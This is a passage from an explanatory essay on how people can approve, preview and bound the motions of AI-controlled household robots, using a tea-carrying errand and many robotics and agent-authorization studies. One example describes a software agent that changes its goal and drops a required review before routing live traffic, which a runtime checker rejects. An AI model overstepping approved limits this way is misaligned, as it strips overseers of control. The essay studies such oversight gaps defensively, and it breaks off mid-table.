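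To preview the whole errand at once, software has to supply the images the cameras haven't taken yet. A simulator can render them from a digital copy of the kitchen, like the one Wu and colleagues used to choose among candidate motions. A learned model can also predict them as video. Some policies, such as DreamZero, already generate future video together with their actions (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *RoboDoctor*). Others save computing time by omitting the video or predicting only a compressed version of the future (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Agent*), so they would have no video to show.

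With either method, an error in an early image affects every chunk computed from it. A predicted video could look convincing and still be wrong about how the tea moves or whether the sitter leans forward.

Even a perfect simulation would show only one sample of what the policy might do. Suppose, with invented figures, that the policy carries the mug around the chair in 80% of runs and across the sitter's lap in the other 20%. If the preview and the real run are independent, the chance that the person sees the safe route and then gets the other one is:

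0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

So in about one errand in six, the preview would avoid the lap but the executed motion would cross it. Ten previews would show the lap route at least once 89% of the time, but they would usually miss a route that the policy took in only 2% of runs.

In *SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people demonstrate tasks with handheld grippers while π0.5, running on a server, predicts what it would do from the same view. The researchers argue that a single prediction may not represent the policy well, because several actions can be valid in the same situation. They sample several action chunks and draw the resulting hand paths together in the person's headset. The predictions take about 300 milliseconds to arrive.

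The display is meant to help collect better training data, so no robot moves and nobody approves anything. But it might also help an approver. A tight bundle of paths would suggest that the policy's next movement is predictable, and a bundle that split around both sides of the chair would be a good reason to reject it. The display would still show only the hand, and only one chunk ahead.

### Auriga: preview the whole motion, then follow it

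A robot can avoid the sampling problem if it plans a long movement in advance and doesn't change the plan while moving. StellarEdge AI's *Auriga Technical Report* (November 2026) describes software that lets GPT-6 Astra operate a robot this way, without a learned policy. The developers first measured how much of the model's failure came from its decisions and how much from the arm, using 210 runs of RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

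When the model controlled the arms through the benchmark's reference interface, it succeeded in 22.5% of runs. The developers then removed the arms and had the simulator move the object directly, stopping it if it hit something and letting it settle at the end. The model still chose the object and each position along its route. Success rose to 76.2% overall, and from 2.5% to 65.0% in the tasks that demanded the most precision.

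With the arms, the model usually identified the right object and destination. It failed when the gripper missed by a few millimetres, dropped the object on the way or hit the rim of a container. A person who reviewed only where each object was supposed to go would have been checking the part the model already did fairly well.

Auriga succeeded in 59.2% of the same runs, which closes about two-thirds of the gap:

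(59.2 − 22.5) ÷ (76.2 − 22.5) = 68.3%

Better measurements of the scene account for some of the gain. The rest of the system works as follows:

1. The model describes a complete sequence for one or both arms, such as approach, grasp, lift, carry and release, with a speed for each movement.
2. The software plans the entire sequence. If it can't plan one part, nothing runs.
3. The software draws the gripper paths and arm positions on the camera image. It also reports how long each part would take and how close the robot would come to obstacles that the model has listed.
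4. If the model accepts the preview, the robot follows that exact trajectory, with no further planning.
5. After each movement, the software compares the gripper's actual position and angle with the preview. If either differs by more than the tolerance, the robot stops and holds its pose. The model then receives the measured error, a list of the movements that didn't run and a new camera image.

The default tolerance is 10 millimetres in position and 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, in angle. The model can change both for each movement. It can also skip reviewing the preview, though the software always produces one.

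The preview doesn't predict contact with objects. If a finger lands on the rim of a basket, the software detects the problem only when the gripper ends up in the wrong place. That is reasonable for baskets but less so for people, because a very stiff arm, at 10,000 newtons per metre, could press with 100 newtons without exceeding the 10-millimetre tolerance. That is well over the ISO limit of 65 newtons for the face.

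The check can miss a spill because the gripper may stay exactly on its path while tea runs out of the mug. For such cases, the model can add checkpoints where the robot pauses and the model looks at a new image. More pauses aren't always better, though. In 50 test cases, Auriga succeeded in 42 when the model chose the checkpoints and in 37 when the software forced a pause after nearly every gripper action.

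Without previews, it succeeded in 36 of the same 50 cases. The difference is modest for such a small sample. But the robot made about one motion per run with a clearance risk that a preview would have shown, so the previews contained useful warnings.

GPT-6 Astra was the reviewer in all these tests, so the results don't show whether a person would notice the same problems. Rosen and colleagues' participants missed quite a few collisions in a simpler scene. The simulated world also paused while the model examined each preview, so when the robot moved, every object was still where the preview had shown it. Runs were slow, averaging 18.8 minutes of real time.

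In a real kitchen, the scene can change after the sitter approves the preview. If the sitter then put out a hand, a robot that replayed its trajectory exactly could hit the hand, whereas a policy that reacted to new images might avoid it. A safety filter could protect the hand, but only by changing the approved motion.

### Previews of shorter movements

RoboDoctor keeps the learned policy and previews its motion in short pieces. The policy proposes 32 steps at a time. Before the robot moves, the software calculates the arm positions that the proposed joint angles would produce and shows them to a general AI model called the Doctor. The Doctor can release up to 16 of the steps unchanged or replace them with a correction of up to five steps. The software then discards the rest of the proposal and takes new images, so the policy can still react to what has happened.

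This preview shows only the robot, so a person could see the wrist tipping too far, but not the tea spilling, the handle slipping in the gripper or the chair moving when the arm bumps it. Yu and colleagues write that physical effects "must be established through execution". Their system succeeded in 49.44% of simulated runs, but that figure comes from runs selected afterwards and reflects the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the preview helped.

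A person could hardly take over the Doctor's job. At 20 commands a second, a 30-second errand takes 600 commands, so a person releasing at most 16 at a time would have to make at least 38 decisions.

World Action Agent previews larger movements and lets a vision-language model edit them. The model chooses a target pose for the gripper, and a conventional planner searches for a path to it. The software then overlays a see-through robot in that pose on every camera view and reports whether the movement is feasible. The model can rotate or shift the virtual gripper and try again while the real robot stays still. In one example, the model rotated an infeasible grasp until the planner found a path, then moved the grasp closer to the object's handle.

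The software also selects two close-up views at right angles to each other. In another example, a bowl looked aligned in one view but was clearly off target in the other. Someone who approved a motion from a single picture on a phone could easily miss this kind of misalignment.

For the mug, the preview would show the robot's pose at the shelf more clearly than its route past the chair. Zhang and colleagues also let the model use new images to make small corrections after each planned movement. These corrections often determine whether a placement succeeds, but they can't appear in a preview. The preview would therefore not show the last few centimetres of the mug's path, right beside the sitter.

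### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

NASA has used a similar division of work on Mars. The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned, according to the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) article *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude used orbital images and ground-slope data to place waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, JPL engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.

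The engineers also made small changes themselves. In one example from Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen showed the ripples more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. Their review was useful because they had information that the planner lacked. A sitter who knows that the mug is full and the tea is hot may be in the same position.

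Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav system steers around obstacles the rover detects, so the engineers did not approve every turn of the wheels. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* replays the second drive with the path options the rover evaluated from moment to moment. The rover's planners use such replays afterwards to understand why it took one path over the others. JPL also published an orbital image of that drive with the planned route in magenta and the actual route in orange.

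AutoNav isn't a learned VLA policy, so the drives give little evidence of how closely such a policy would keep to a checked route. Mars is also a much easier place to preview motion. The rocks don't move, there are no people beside the route, and on 10 December the rover averaged less than 3 centimetres a second. A signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so engineers can't steer the rover live and have good reason to spend hours checking a drive in advance.

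A household robot could still make a map like the published one by saving the previewed path of the mug and drawing the actual path over it. The household could then see how far the two paths differed on each errand. After a few weeks, the household would have some evidence of how much to trust the next preview, at least with the chair in its usual place.

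## Can a person approve limits on the motion instead?

A map of past errands helps a household predict the robot's next path, but the robot could still take a different one, such as across someone's lap. Instead of approving a path, a person could approve a step of the plan together with limits on the motion, such as a top speed or a region the arm must not enter. The policy would still choose the motion, and the person's approval would cover any motion within those limits.

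Earlier, R(s) stood for every motion that starts in situation s and ends with the mug on the shelf. Adding limits gives a smaller set:

A(s) = every motion in R(s) that stays within all the limits

Accepting every motion in A(s) is much more reasonable than accepting every motion in R(s), because A(s) excludes the quick swing past the sitter's face. The same limits can also apply to failed attempts and to retries by a policy that has changed since the approval, as in FAR.

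### Limits for the mug errand

A person might approve "put the mug on the shelf" with the limits below. The figures are illustrative. "Ordinary sensors" means depth cameras, joint sensors and motor-current readings, without touch-sensitive skin or fingertip sensors.

| Limit | Setting | Can the robot keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed near the person | No part of the arm above 0.3 m/s within a metre of the sitter | Enforceable by a filter |
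| Maximum tilt | Mug within 15° of upright | Enforceable by a filter, unless the mug slips in the grip |
| Spills | No tea outside the mug | Checkable only afterwards, from images |
| Grip, upper end | At most 25 newtons | Enforceable by a filter that caps the gripper's motor torque |
| Grip, lower end | Enough to stop the mug slipping | Not measurable with ordinary sensors |
| Keep-out space | Arm and mug at least half a metre from the sitter's head, and never above the lap | Enforceable by a filter |
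| Permitted contacts, objects | Gripper with mug, mug with counter and shelf, nothing else | Enforceable by a filter, for objects in its map |
| Permitted contacts, people | None, not even a brush against a sleeve | Not measurable with ordinary sensors |
| Retries | Two after the first attempt | Enforceable by a counter, once someone defines an attempt |

The limits are enforceable only if the conditions that apply to any safety filter hold, such as accurate tracking of the sitter's head. The approval should also state what the robot does when no permitted motion remains, for example setting the mug down upright on the nearest clear surface.

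The sitter probably cares most about the spill, which the robot can detect only once it has happened. The limits on tilt and speed are imperfect substitutes for a limit on spilling. When an arm brakes steadily at 2.5 metres per second squared, the surface of the tea tilts by about 14° even if the mug stays level. A robot could therefore stay within both limits and still spill a full mug by braking sharply. A better limit would combine tilt and acceleration and depend on how full the mug is.

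### Limits from ordinary language

Few people would specify a tilt in degrees, so software has to translate what they say into numbers. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a system that does this for a wheeled robot. For each sentence, GPT-4o fills in a form with the type of limit, the object, the distance to keep, and the top speeds for driving and turning. Cameras locate the object, and a filter applies the limit. "Move slowly near the sofa" specifies the object and the kind of limit, but for "be extra careful near stairs", GPT-4o also has to interpret "careful".

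The researchers gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It produced correct limits in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. Asking is a good way to handle an unclear instruction, but 12 instructions make a small test. In simulation, the robot followed instructions about speed in 93% of runs, compared with 17% when it used a filter that only avoided collisions. With two vaguer warnings, the robot never broke a limit but reached its goal in only 60% of runs.

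Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, didn't rely on a person to state the limits. Their software builds a labelled 3D map of the scene and asks GPT-4o three kinds of question about the object in the gripper:

- Would it be unsafe to hold this object above, under or around each of the other objects? (The software uses 12 such relationships.)
- Should the robot take extra care near each of them?
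- May the robot rotate the object freely?

For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are that the cup must not go above the laptop, the robot should take care near the laptop, and the cup must stay upright. The robot may carry a dry sponge over the same laptop. The software turns the first answer into a forbidden region extending up from the laptop. The second lowers the speed limit for the gripper as it approaches that region, in one demonstration to a quarter of the usual maximum.

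To measure how often GPT-4o was right, the researchers wrote a test set of more than 50 correct limits:

| How the software asked | Share of generated limits that were correct | Share of correct limits that GPT-4o found |
|---|---|---|
| All limits in one request | 29% | 78% |
| One question at a time | 60% | 99% |

At these rates, for an errand that needs six limits, the single request would produce about 16 limits and still miss one of the six. Separate questions would produce about ten, nearly always including all six. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so it could be less accurate in an unfamiliar kitchen.

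In the robot experiments, the software queried GPT-4o several times with each question about position and used the majority answer. This reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. Brunke and colleagues describe no step in which a person reviews the limits. Feng and colleagues' system consults the user when a sentence is unclear, but they don't describe the user confirming the other limits.

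A person could reasonably review these limits, because most of GPT-4o's errors were unnecessary limits. Someone reading the list can easily delete "don't hold the mug above the book" if the book is an old newspaper. Noticing a missing limit is harder, but GPT-4o omitted few when it was asked separate questions.

When people remotely controlled the arm while it held a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm broke a limit 59% of the time without a filter, 42% of the time with a collision filter, and never with the new filter. The experiment didn't test whether these were the right limits. The scenes were also static, whereas a sitter moves.

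The rule about keeping the cup upright was weaker than the others. Brunke and colleagues made rotation a penalty rather than a strict limit, to reduce the risk that no command would satisfy every limit. The filter balances this penalty against following the original command. The gripper's median rotation speed was 75% lower with the cup than with the sponge, but the cup could still tilt. The penalty also compares the gripper's angle with its angle at pickup, so a cup picked up at a slant would tend to stay slanted.

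*Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao) extends this approach to two-armed robots controlled by a VLA model, again with rules against holding liquids above electronics.

A stricter design limits what the language model can request. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the model can only call listed skills with settings inside fixed ranges, and the software rejects anything else. The software then checks every candidate motion for collisions before the robot moves. The system has been tested on real pouring tasks, but it needs a motion template for every skill, and developers use learned policies largely to avoid writing those templates.

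### A formal limit on contact

None of these systems limits how hard a robot may press on someone. Feng and colleagues describe force limits and fragile objects as a "nontrivial but important next step". Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose a way to state such a limit as a margin:

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

The margin is 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force at a given moment and F_max is the highest force allowed for that person and body part. The ISO limit for a sustained push on the chest is 140 newtons, so a push of 35 newtons has a margin of 0.75, and a push of 168 newtons has a margin of −0.2, which violates the limit. The same formula works for pressure, energy or acceleration.

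The robot has to predict this margin before it moves, and the prediction may be wrong, so Pagliarani and colleagues use a cautious estimate, L_α. The lowest margin during an action should fall below L_α in at most a fraction α of validation trials. The robot may take an action only if L_α is above zero. Otherwise, it must switch to a fallback that the designers defined in advance.

The designer still has to choose α. At α = 1%, up to ten errands in 1,000 could have a margin below the estimate, and if the estimate is barely above zero, most of those could break the force limit. Like ε, the tolerated chance of harm, α makes explicit a risk that an approval in words leaves out. But α is a poor guide to the actual risk if the home differs from the validation trials, for instance because the sitter moves more suddenly than the people in those trials did.

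The paper also says that a safety claim should specify the intended users, the task, the surroundings, the permitted kinds of contact and any assumed training or protective equipment. In its worked example, a humanoid hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Patients, visitors and staff have separate limits, and the robot uses conservative ones when it can't tell which group a person belongs to. An approval for the mug errand could likewise state whether the seated person is a healthy adult or someone frail.

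These are proposals, and any guarantee depends on the models of contact and injury behind it. The force margin covers blunt impacts and sustained contact. Pagliarani and colleagues write that clamping, sharp objects and heat need further criteria, so the margin wouldn't cover a scald or a finger trapped against the shelf.

### Telling the policy how to move

A person can also give the policy the limits as part of its instructions. According to *TempoVLA* (2026), a VLA model's speed is normally "silently inherited from its demonstration data". The paper proposes making speed an explicit input. *ExecVLA* (2026) adds training labels for details such as the shape of a path, the timing of contact, and whether to pull something open slightly, halfway or completely.

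The most developed example is π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released on 16 April 2026. The announcement, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), explains that its prompts state how the robot should do a task as well as what it should do. The technical paper, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, lists the inputs:

- **Speed** is the length of the whole episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps.
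- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5.
- **Mistake** states whether the robot makes an error in this stretch of motion.
- **Subgoal images** show what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate model generates them and replaces them at least every four seconds.

In training, these labels describe what happened in each recording, including slow and clumsy ones, so the model can learn from poor recordings without copying them by default. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies a fast, top-quality run without mistakes.

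Ai and colleagues give evidence that the inputs matter. A version of π0.7 trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels did worse on laundry, espresso and box-building tasks, mainly because it completed fewer per hour. When they added lower-quality laundry recordings to the training data, the model with labels kept improving, while the one without them sometimes got worse. With subgoal images, which were essential for this, π0.7 could also go against patterns in its training data. For example, it could move food from the microwave to the fridge, even though every recording of that task showed the reverse.

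None of this shows that the robot moves slowly when someone asks it to. In the experiments, the researchers always requested the 15th percentile length for the task, shorter than about 85% of the recordings. They measured success and tasks per hour, but did not compare requested lengths with actual ones.

Even if π0.7 followed the speed input perfectly, the input would be a poor limit for the mug errand. At 50 steps a second, a request for 1,500 steps covers any motion lasting 25 to 35 seconds. The robot could pause at the counter for 20 seconds, swing the tea past the sitter's face in one second, and still finish on time. A subgoal image could show more than a sentence would, such as the mug upright on the shelf with the gripper on its handle, but it wouldn't show the path there.

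Tests of other policies suggest that instructions about manner often have little effect. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the attention-guided filter, reran failed simulated episodes in three ways: with new random noise, with a correction that described how to fix the failure, or with that correction reversed, such as "left" in place of "right". For three general VLA models, 28.2% of the failed episodes succeeded on a plain retry, compared with 12.8% with the correction and 11.8% with the reversed one. The content of the correction made no clear difference.

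The team suspected that the training data was responsible, because most robot datasets pair a whole episode with one sentence about the task. They retrained five kinds of model with descriptions of each movement. The robots then moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of episodes. Before retraining, the figure was about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Even after retraining, a robot would still pass the chair on the wrong side about one time in six. On harder tests, such as following a stated path around a transparent barrier, none of the models was reliable.

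### Requests and enforced bounds

*TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests software outside the policy that adjusts the robot's pace to match the instruction. The software detects the word "quickly" or "slowly" in the policy's internal activity, then multiplies the commanded hand movements by 1.3 or 0.7. In 40 simulated tasks with one of these words added to the instructions, π0.5 alone completed the task at the requested pace in 52.6% of runs. With the software, it did so in 89.7%.

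But "slowly" still doesn't set a maximum speed. If the policy commands 1 metre per second, the program reduces it to 0.7, more than twice the limit in the mug table. The program also leaves the wrist's rotation commands unchanged, so the mug could tip as fast as before.

A request makes some motions less likely. An enforced bound removes them, as long as the filter's assumptions hold. For the speed limit near the sitter, the difference is:

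- Request: P(speed above 0.3 m/s | "move slowly") is lower than it would be without the words.
- Bound: software reduces any command above 0.3 m/s before it reaches the motors.

Requests and bounds also need different evidence. Testers must measure how often a policy follows a request, and measure again after every retraining. Enforcing a bound depends mainly on the sensors, the filter and the motors, so much of the evidence for it remains valid when the policy changes.

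Requests to the policy and bounds enforced by a filter work best together. If the policy already tends to move slowly near people, the filter has less to correct and the arm is less likely to stall. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly argue that safety should shape the policy's behaviour early, because a filter that acts only at the limit may intervene abruptly or find no safe command. An approval screen should still label each line as a request or a bound, because "Keep the mug level" looks the same either way, but the sitter can rely on it far more if a filter enforces it.

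### Will anyone read the limits?

A person asked to approve nine limits for every cup of tea may well stop reading them within a week. Generated lists could be much longer. One of Brunke and colleagues' demonstrations had 17 objects in the scene, and 12 relationships for each object would mean 204 questions about position alone.

Unlike an unread plan, an unread limit can still protect someone, because a filter that holds the arm to 0.3 metres per second works whether or not anyone looked at the number. But when the person approving the limit hasn't read it, the protection comes from whoever chose the default, and the approval adds very little.

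It would make sense for the manufacturer to set speeds and forces, since few people can tell whether 0.3 metres per second is safe near a face. But the person knows that the mug is full, that the tea is hot and that the guest in the chair has poor eyesight. They could enter those facts on the screen, which could show only the limits that differ from last time.

### When the limits block the task

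Tight limits can make an errand impossible. If the sitter's head is 60 centimetres from the only free spot on the shelf, a half-metre keep-out zone leaves 10 centimetres for the mug and the gripper, which is probably too little. Perception errors make this worse. Feng and colleagues compared their system with an earlier method that tended to overestimate the size of objects. When told to avoid an object or area, the earlier method timed out for this reason in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for theirs.

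Before asking for approval, software could check for this by having a conventional planner search for at least one motion within the limits. If it finds none, the robot could report which limit is preventing the motion, and the person could move the chair or choose another shelf. They could also relax the limit, but they should know that they are doing so. The speed limit adds little time, since covering the last metre to the shelf and the first metre back at 0.3 metres per second takes about seven seconds in total.

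### Hazards that aren't on the list

No finite list covers every hazard. The 99% in Brunke and colleagues' test is a share of the limits the researchers thought to write down, so a danger they overlooked couldn't lower GPT-4o's score. The format also restricts the list. Feng and colleagues' form has no field for tilt, grip or force, so it couldn't record "don't squeeze the paper cup" until someone added one.

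Listing what the robot may do, and forbidding the rest, covers more than listing what it may not do. A rule that allows contact only between the gripper and the mug, and between the mug and the counter or shelf, excludes contact with a vase, a cat or a hearing aid without naming them. Some research instead allows whatever isn't forbidden. In one task from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), instructions follow the template "avoid the <obstacle name>", and the robot may collide with objects the instruction leaves out. This is convenient for testing whether a filter responds to language, but it would be a poor rule for a robot in a living room.

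A list of permitted contacts covers only hazards that involve contact with the robot or the mug during the errand. If a toddler is playing on the floor and the free shelf is low, the robot could leave a mug of scalding tea within the child's reach without breaking any limit in the table.

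## When does replanning void an earlier approval?

If a toddler comes into the room after the robot has picked up the tea, the approved plan and its motion limits stay the same, but the person who approved them might now say no. They may have agreed to the errand because the shelf was free, the sitter was settled in the chair and no child was about. A later change voids the approval if the person's reasons for agreeing no longer hold. A robot can't check this directly because it has no access to those reasons, so designers need a rule that approximates the check.

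### Four kinds of change

The most common change is a new motion for the same subgoal. The policy produces a new chunk of motion about every second, so an approval that lapsed with each one would be useless. A person who saw no preview can't have based their approval on a particular path. The approval should therefore remain valid as long as the motion stays within any limits attached to it. A retry is also a new motion, but if the failed attempt left the mug on its side, the scene has changed too.

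The robot may also keep the subgoal but change the method, for example by sliding the mug along the counter or bringing in its second arm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of how software agents get permission to act, describes a similar case. An assistant can prepare a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger set of records to an outside service. Permission for the first plan doesn't cover the disclosure in the second. In the mug errand, a second arm would take up space beside the sitter that the approver may have expected to stay clear. Pixel's rule requires confirmation when the list changes, so it wouldn't require confirmation for this change of method.

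New or reordered subgoals are the easiest changes to detect, because software can compare the new list with the approved one. Some changes are harmless, such as an extra step to look at the shelf. Others matter even when every subgoal was in the approved plan. If that plan was to put a lid on a mug of tea and then carry it, and the planner moves the lid to the end, the robot carries the tea uncovered. Timing also matters. *Robust-TAMP*, the system in *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026), decides which actions can continue while it replans and where to insert a correction, so a robot built this way could still be moving while a person considers the new plan.

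The hardest case is when the scene changes but the plan doesn't, because nothing on the list shows that the approval needs another look. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured how often the verdict on an action changed between approval and use in five simulated software systems. With the same delay in each system, verdicts changed between 5.3% and 48.4% of the time, so an approval's age doesn't reliably show whether it still holds. A kitchen can stay the same for an hour or change in two seconds. The paper recommends checking each approval again at the moment of use, with a fallback if it has expired.

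*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead treats consent as weakening gradually. In its example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance" from a robot nurse. The nurse delegates to a pharmacy robot, which delegates to a bedside robot that gives the medication, perhaps hours later. The system scores this weakening and asks the patient again when the score passes a threshold. This suits long chains of delegation, but such a score might hardly change if a toddler walks in two seconds after the approval.

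### How a surgical robot asks again

Surgical robots face the changed-scene problem because soft tissue moves after someone has planned the stitches. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews together two ends of a cut intestine. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review, calls it the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous surgical assistance. STAR has operated on artificial tissue and live pigs, with a person approving each plan:

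1. The operator requests a plan. STAR waits for a pause in breathing, scans the tissue and generates two sets of stitch positions, discarding any that are unusable.
2. The operator selects one set.
3. STAR places a stitch and images the tissue again.
4. If any marker on the tissue has moved more than 3 millimetres, STAR recommends a new plan, which the operator has to start and approve. Otherwise, it suggests continuing with the current one.

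The threshold is 3 millimetres because a larger shift would exceed half the width of the tool's jaw, and the old plan would then misplace stitches. STAR compares each image with the one from the start of the plan, so small shifts add up. If it compared each image only with the previous one, the tissue could drift a centimetre in 2-millimetre steps without triggering a new plan.

In the tests on artificial tissue, simulated breathing also moved the tissue by 3 millimetres, but STAR didn't replan in response. It times the needle for the pause between breaths, so the approved plan already allows for that movement. Similarly, an approval for the mug errand could allow for a seated person who shifts in the chair but not for one who stands up.

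Asking the operator for approval again takes time. Saeidi and colleagues deliberately disturbed each artificial tissue sample three times, and replanning and supervision contributed 19.66 minutes to the average total of 55.41. Surgeons using a remote-controlled robot took 31.96 minutes. In four live pigs, planning and supervision took 18.7 minutes on average, about 30% of the total. The researchers also required the operator to approve firing the needle in the pigs, but not on artificial tissue.

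STAR's operator approves positions that software can compare with the tissue, but the instruction "put the mug on the shelf" contains no positions. To make the same comparison, a household robot would have to record where the chair, the sitter's head and the free spot were at the time of approval. Someone would then have to decide how far each could move before the approval was void, without a jaw width to set the limit. STAR also follows its plan with conventional controllers, under a trained operator's supervision.

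### Goal, steps or effects

Whether a change voids an approval depends on what the person approved. One view is that they approved the goal. People usually ask a robot for a result and may have no opinion about the method. If a human helper found the shelf full and used the side table instead, few people would accuse the helper of acting without permission. This view also fits how some people review plans. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about AI coding agents and found that the practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work.

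A goal can be described in more than one way. "The mug is on the shelf" and "the tea is within the sitter's reach" both describe the errand, but only the second lets the robot put the mug on the side table. A goal, like an approved step, also doesn't specify the route, so the robot could carry the tea across the sitter's lap.

A stricter view is that any change to the listed steps voids the approval. The person read that list, so it is the best evidence of what they agreed to. Software can compare an old list with a new one exactly, without judging which differences matter, and a saved list helps settle later disputes. But this rule requires new approval for trivial additions and misses any change that doesn't alter the wording, such as the use of a second arm.

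An approval could also set limits on the robot's effects, namely what it may touch or move, how close it may come to people, and where the mug may end up. These effects matter to someone sitting beside the robot. The planner can change its method or add steps without new approval, as long as the results stay within those limits. This view best explains why someone would approve motion limits, but it works only if someone has listed the important effects and the robot can predict or detect them.

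### Checks from software-agent research

Research on software agents offers precise versions of the effects view. Most of this work concerns agents that handle data, send messages or make purchases, and it was not designed for robots.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, check a replacement goal against what remains permitted after the steps already taken. The person first approves a structured contract that lists the permitted sequences of effects, forbidden states, resources and outstanding duties. If L is the set of permitted sequences and t is the sequence so far, the remaining permission is:

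t⁻¹L = every sequence u such that t followed by u is in L

Every way the new plan could continue must belong to this set. It must also stay within what the goal above it still allows.

In one example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, and it may direct live traffic to a version, but no version may receive live traffic until someone has recorded a review of it. Suppose the agent selects an unreviewed version, then changes its goal to getting the live service to respond and drops the review. The checker rejects the new goal before any traffic moves, even though each remaining action would be acceptable in another context.

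Suppose the mug's approval lets the robot move one other object. Once the robot has moved a vase, no sequence in t⁻¹L moves a second object. A new plan to move a book would fail the check, although the same plan would have passed if the robot had not moved the vase.

If a relevant condition changes, the system suspends the agent until software has checked the plan again. Most of these checks don't involve the person, who needs to approve only changes to the original contract. In 96 test cases, the system completed all 48 acceptable tasks and prevented every forbidden state in the 48 where the plan had drifted.

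The guarantee requires every relevant effect to pass through the checker. A robot's planner could submit each new subgoal for checking, but a learned policy could push a vase aside partway through an action chunk without submitting anything. Zhu and Wang also exclude physical consequences that their model doesn't represent. Suspending the work is also riskier for an arm holding hot tea than for a software agent.

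Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ADF-EA*, come closer to robotics. Their system controls devices, including robots, though they tested it only in simulation. It ties permission for each action to evidence about the current state and to a record of earlier attempts. Suppose a robot has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the door:

- If the door didn't open and sensors confirm this, the robot may try again, provided the rules for that action allow it.
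- If the door opened but has since closed, the robot may reopen it, because the next step requires an open door.
- If the robot tried to put the object inside but can't confirm the result, it may look again or stop. It may not repeat the action.
- If the door is still open, the system rejects another command to open it.

The system checks each step of a revised plan when the robot reaches it, so accepting the plan doesn't authorise its later steps in advance. Revising the plan also doesn't restore retries that the robot has already used. In three simulated household runs, the researchers closed a container after the robot had opened it. The system allowed one reopening in each run, and the robot finished the task. In three other runs, the researchers withheld the evidence that a placement had succeeded. The system blocked all four attempts to repeat the placement, and the agents stopped without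 finishing.

The software grants these permissions without asking anyone. Before reopening the cabinet, it checks whether the door is open but not why it closed. If someone had shut the door to keep a child out, reopening it would override that decision unless a separate rule prevented the robot from doing so.

Zhou and Zhang propose granting permission in stages. The person first approves limited exploration, then the agent looks for a plan within its existing permission and asks separately for anything beyond it. For the mug errand, the person could let the robot drive over and look at the shelf, then approve carrying the mug once the robot has found a free spot. The survey also recommends reusing an approval for later actions while they stay within its scope and its conditions still hold.

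The same survey distinguishes information that settles a choice within the approval from a request to extend the approval. An image showing that the left end of the shelf is free settles where to put the mug. If the sitter says "just hand it to me", that adds a handover at close range, and the robot has to determine whether the sitter has the authority to approve one, since someone else may have approved the errand.

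### What developers grant when they accept a plan

After their interviews, Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool for reviewing a coding agent's plan before the agent writes any code. The plan states its scope, what the agent could not inspect, its main decisions and the checks that will show whether each phase is complete. It also lists its assumptions and gives the evidence for each, such as a project file or an outside source, or notes that there is none. A developer can reject an assumption, comment on a passage, edit the text or add a check. Anything the developer doesn't reject counts as accepted, so the developer doesn't have to confirm each item.

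Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the standard planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further human input.

| Measure | Standard planning | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests and comments from developers | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
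| Developers' accepted requirements that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed after using Waypoint, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. A clearer display may therefore make people more willing to approve without improving their understanding. The results also show a problem with judging approval by the goal alone, because one agent using a standard plan passed every test of the required behaviour but left out the planned web and mobile changes.

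Felder and colleagues conclude that acceptance grants "permission for a bounded proposal", and they recommend asking again when the scope, assumptions or evidence change. This is their interpretation, since the developers' part ended when they accepted a plan, so nobody had to decide whether a later change needed a new approval. The idea is still useful for robots because a list of assumptions records some of the approver's reasons in a form that software can check. For the mug errand, the list might state that the shelf has a free spot, the sitter will stay seated and no child is in the room.

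### Five events during the mug errand

Suppose the approval includes the limits proposed earlier, such as two retries, half a metre of clearance around the sitter's head, and contact only between the gripper and the mug, and between the mug and the counter or shelf. The three views then give these verdicts:

| Event | Goal | Listed steps | Bounded effects |
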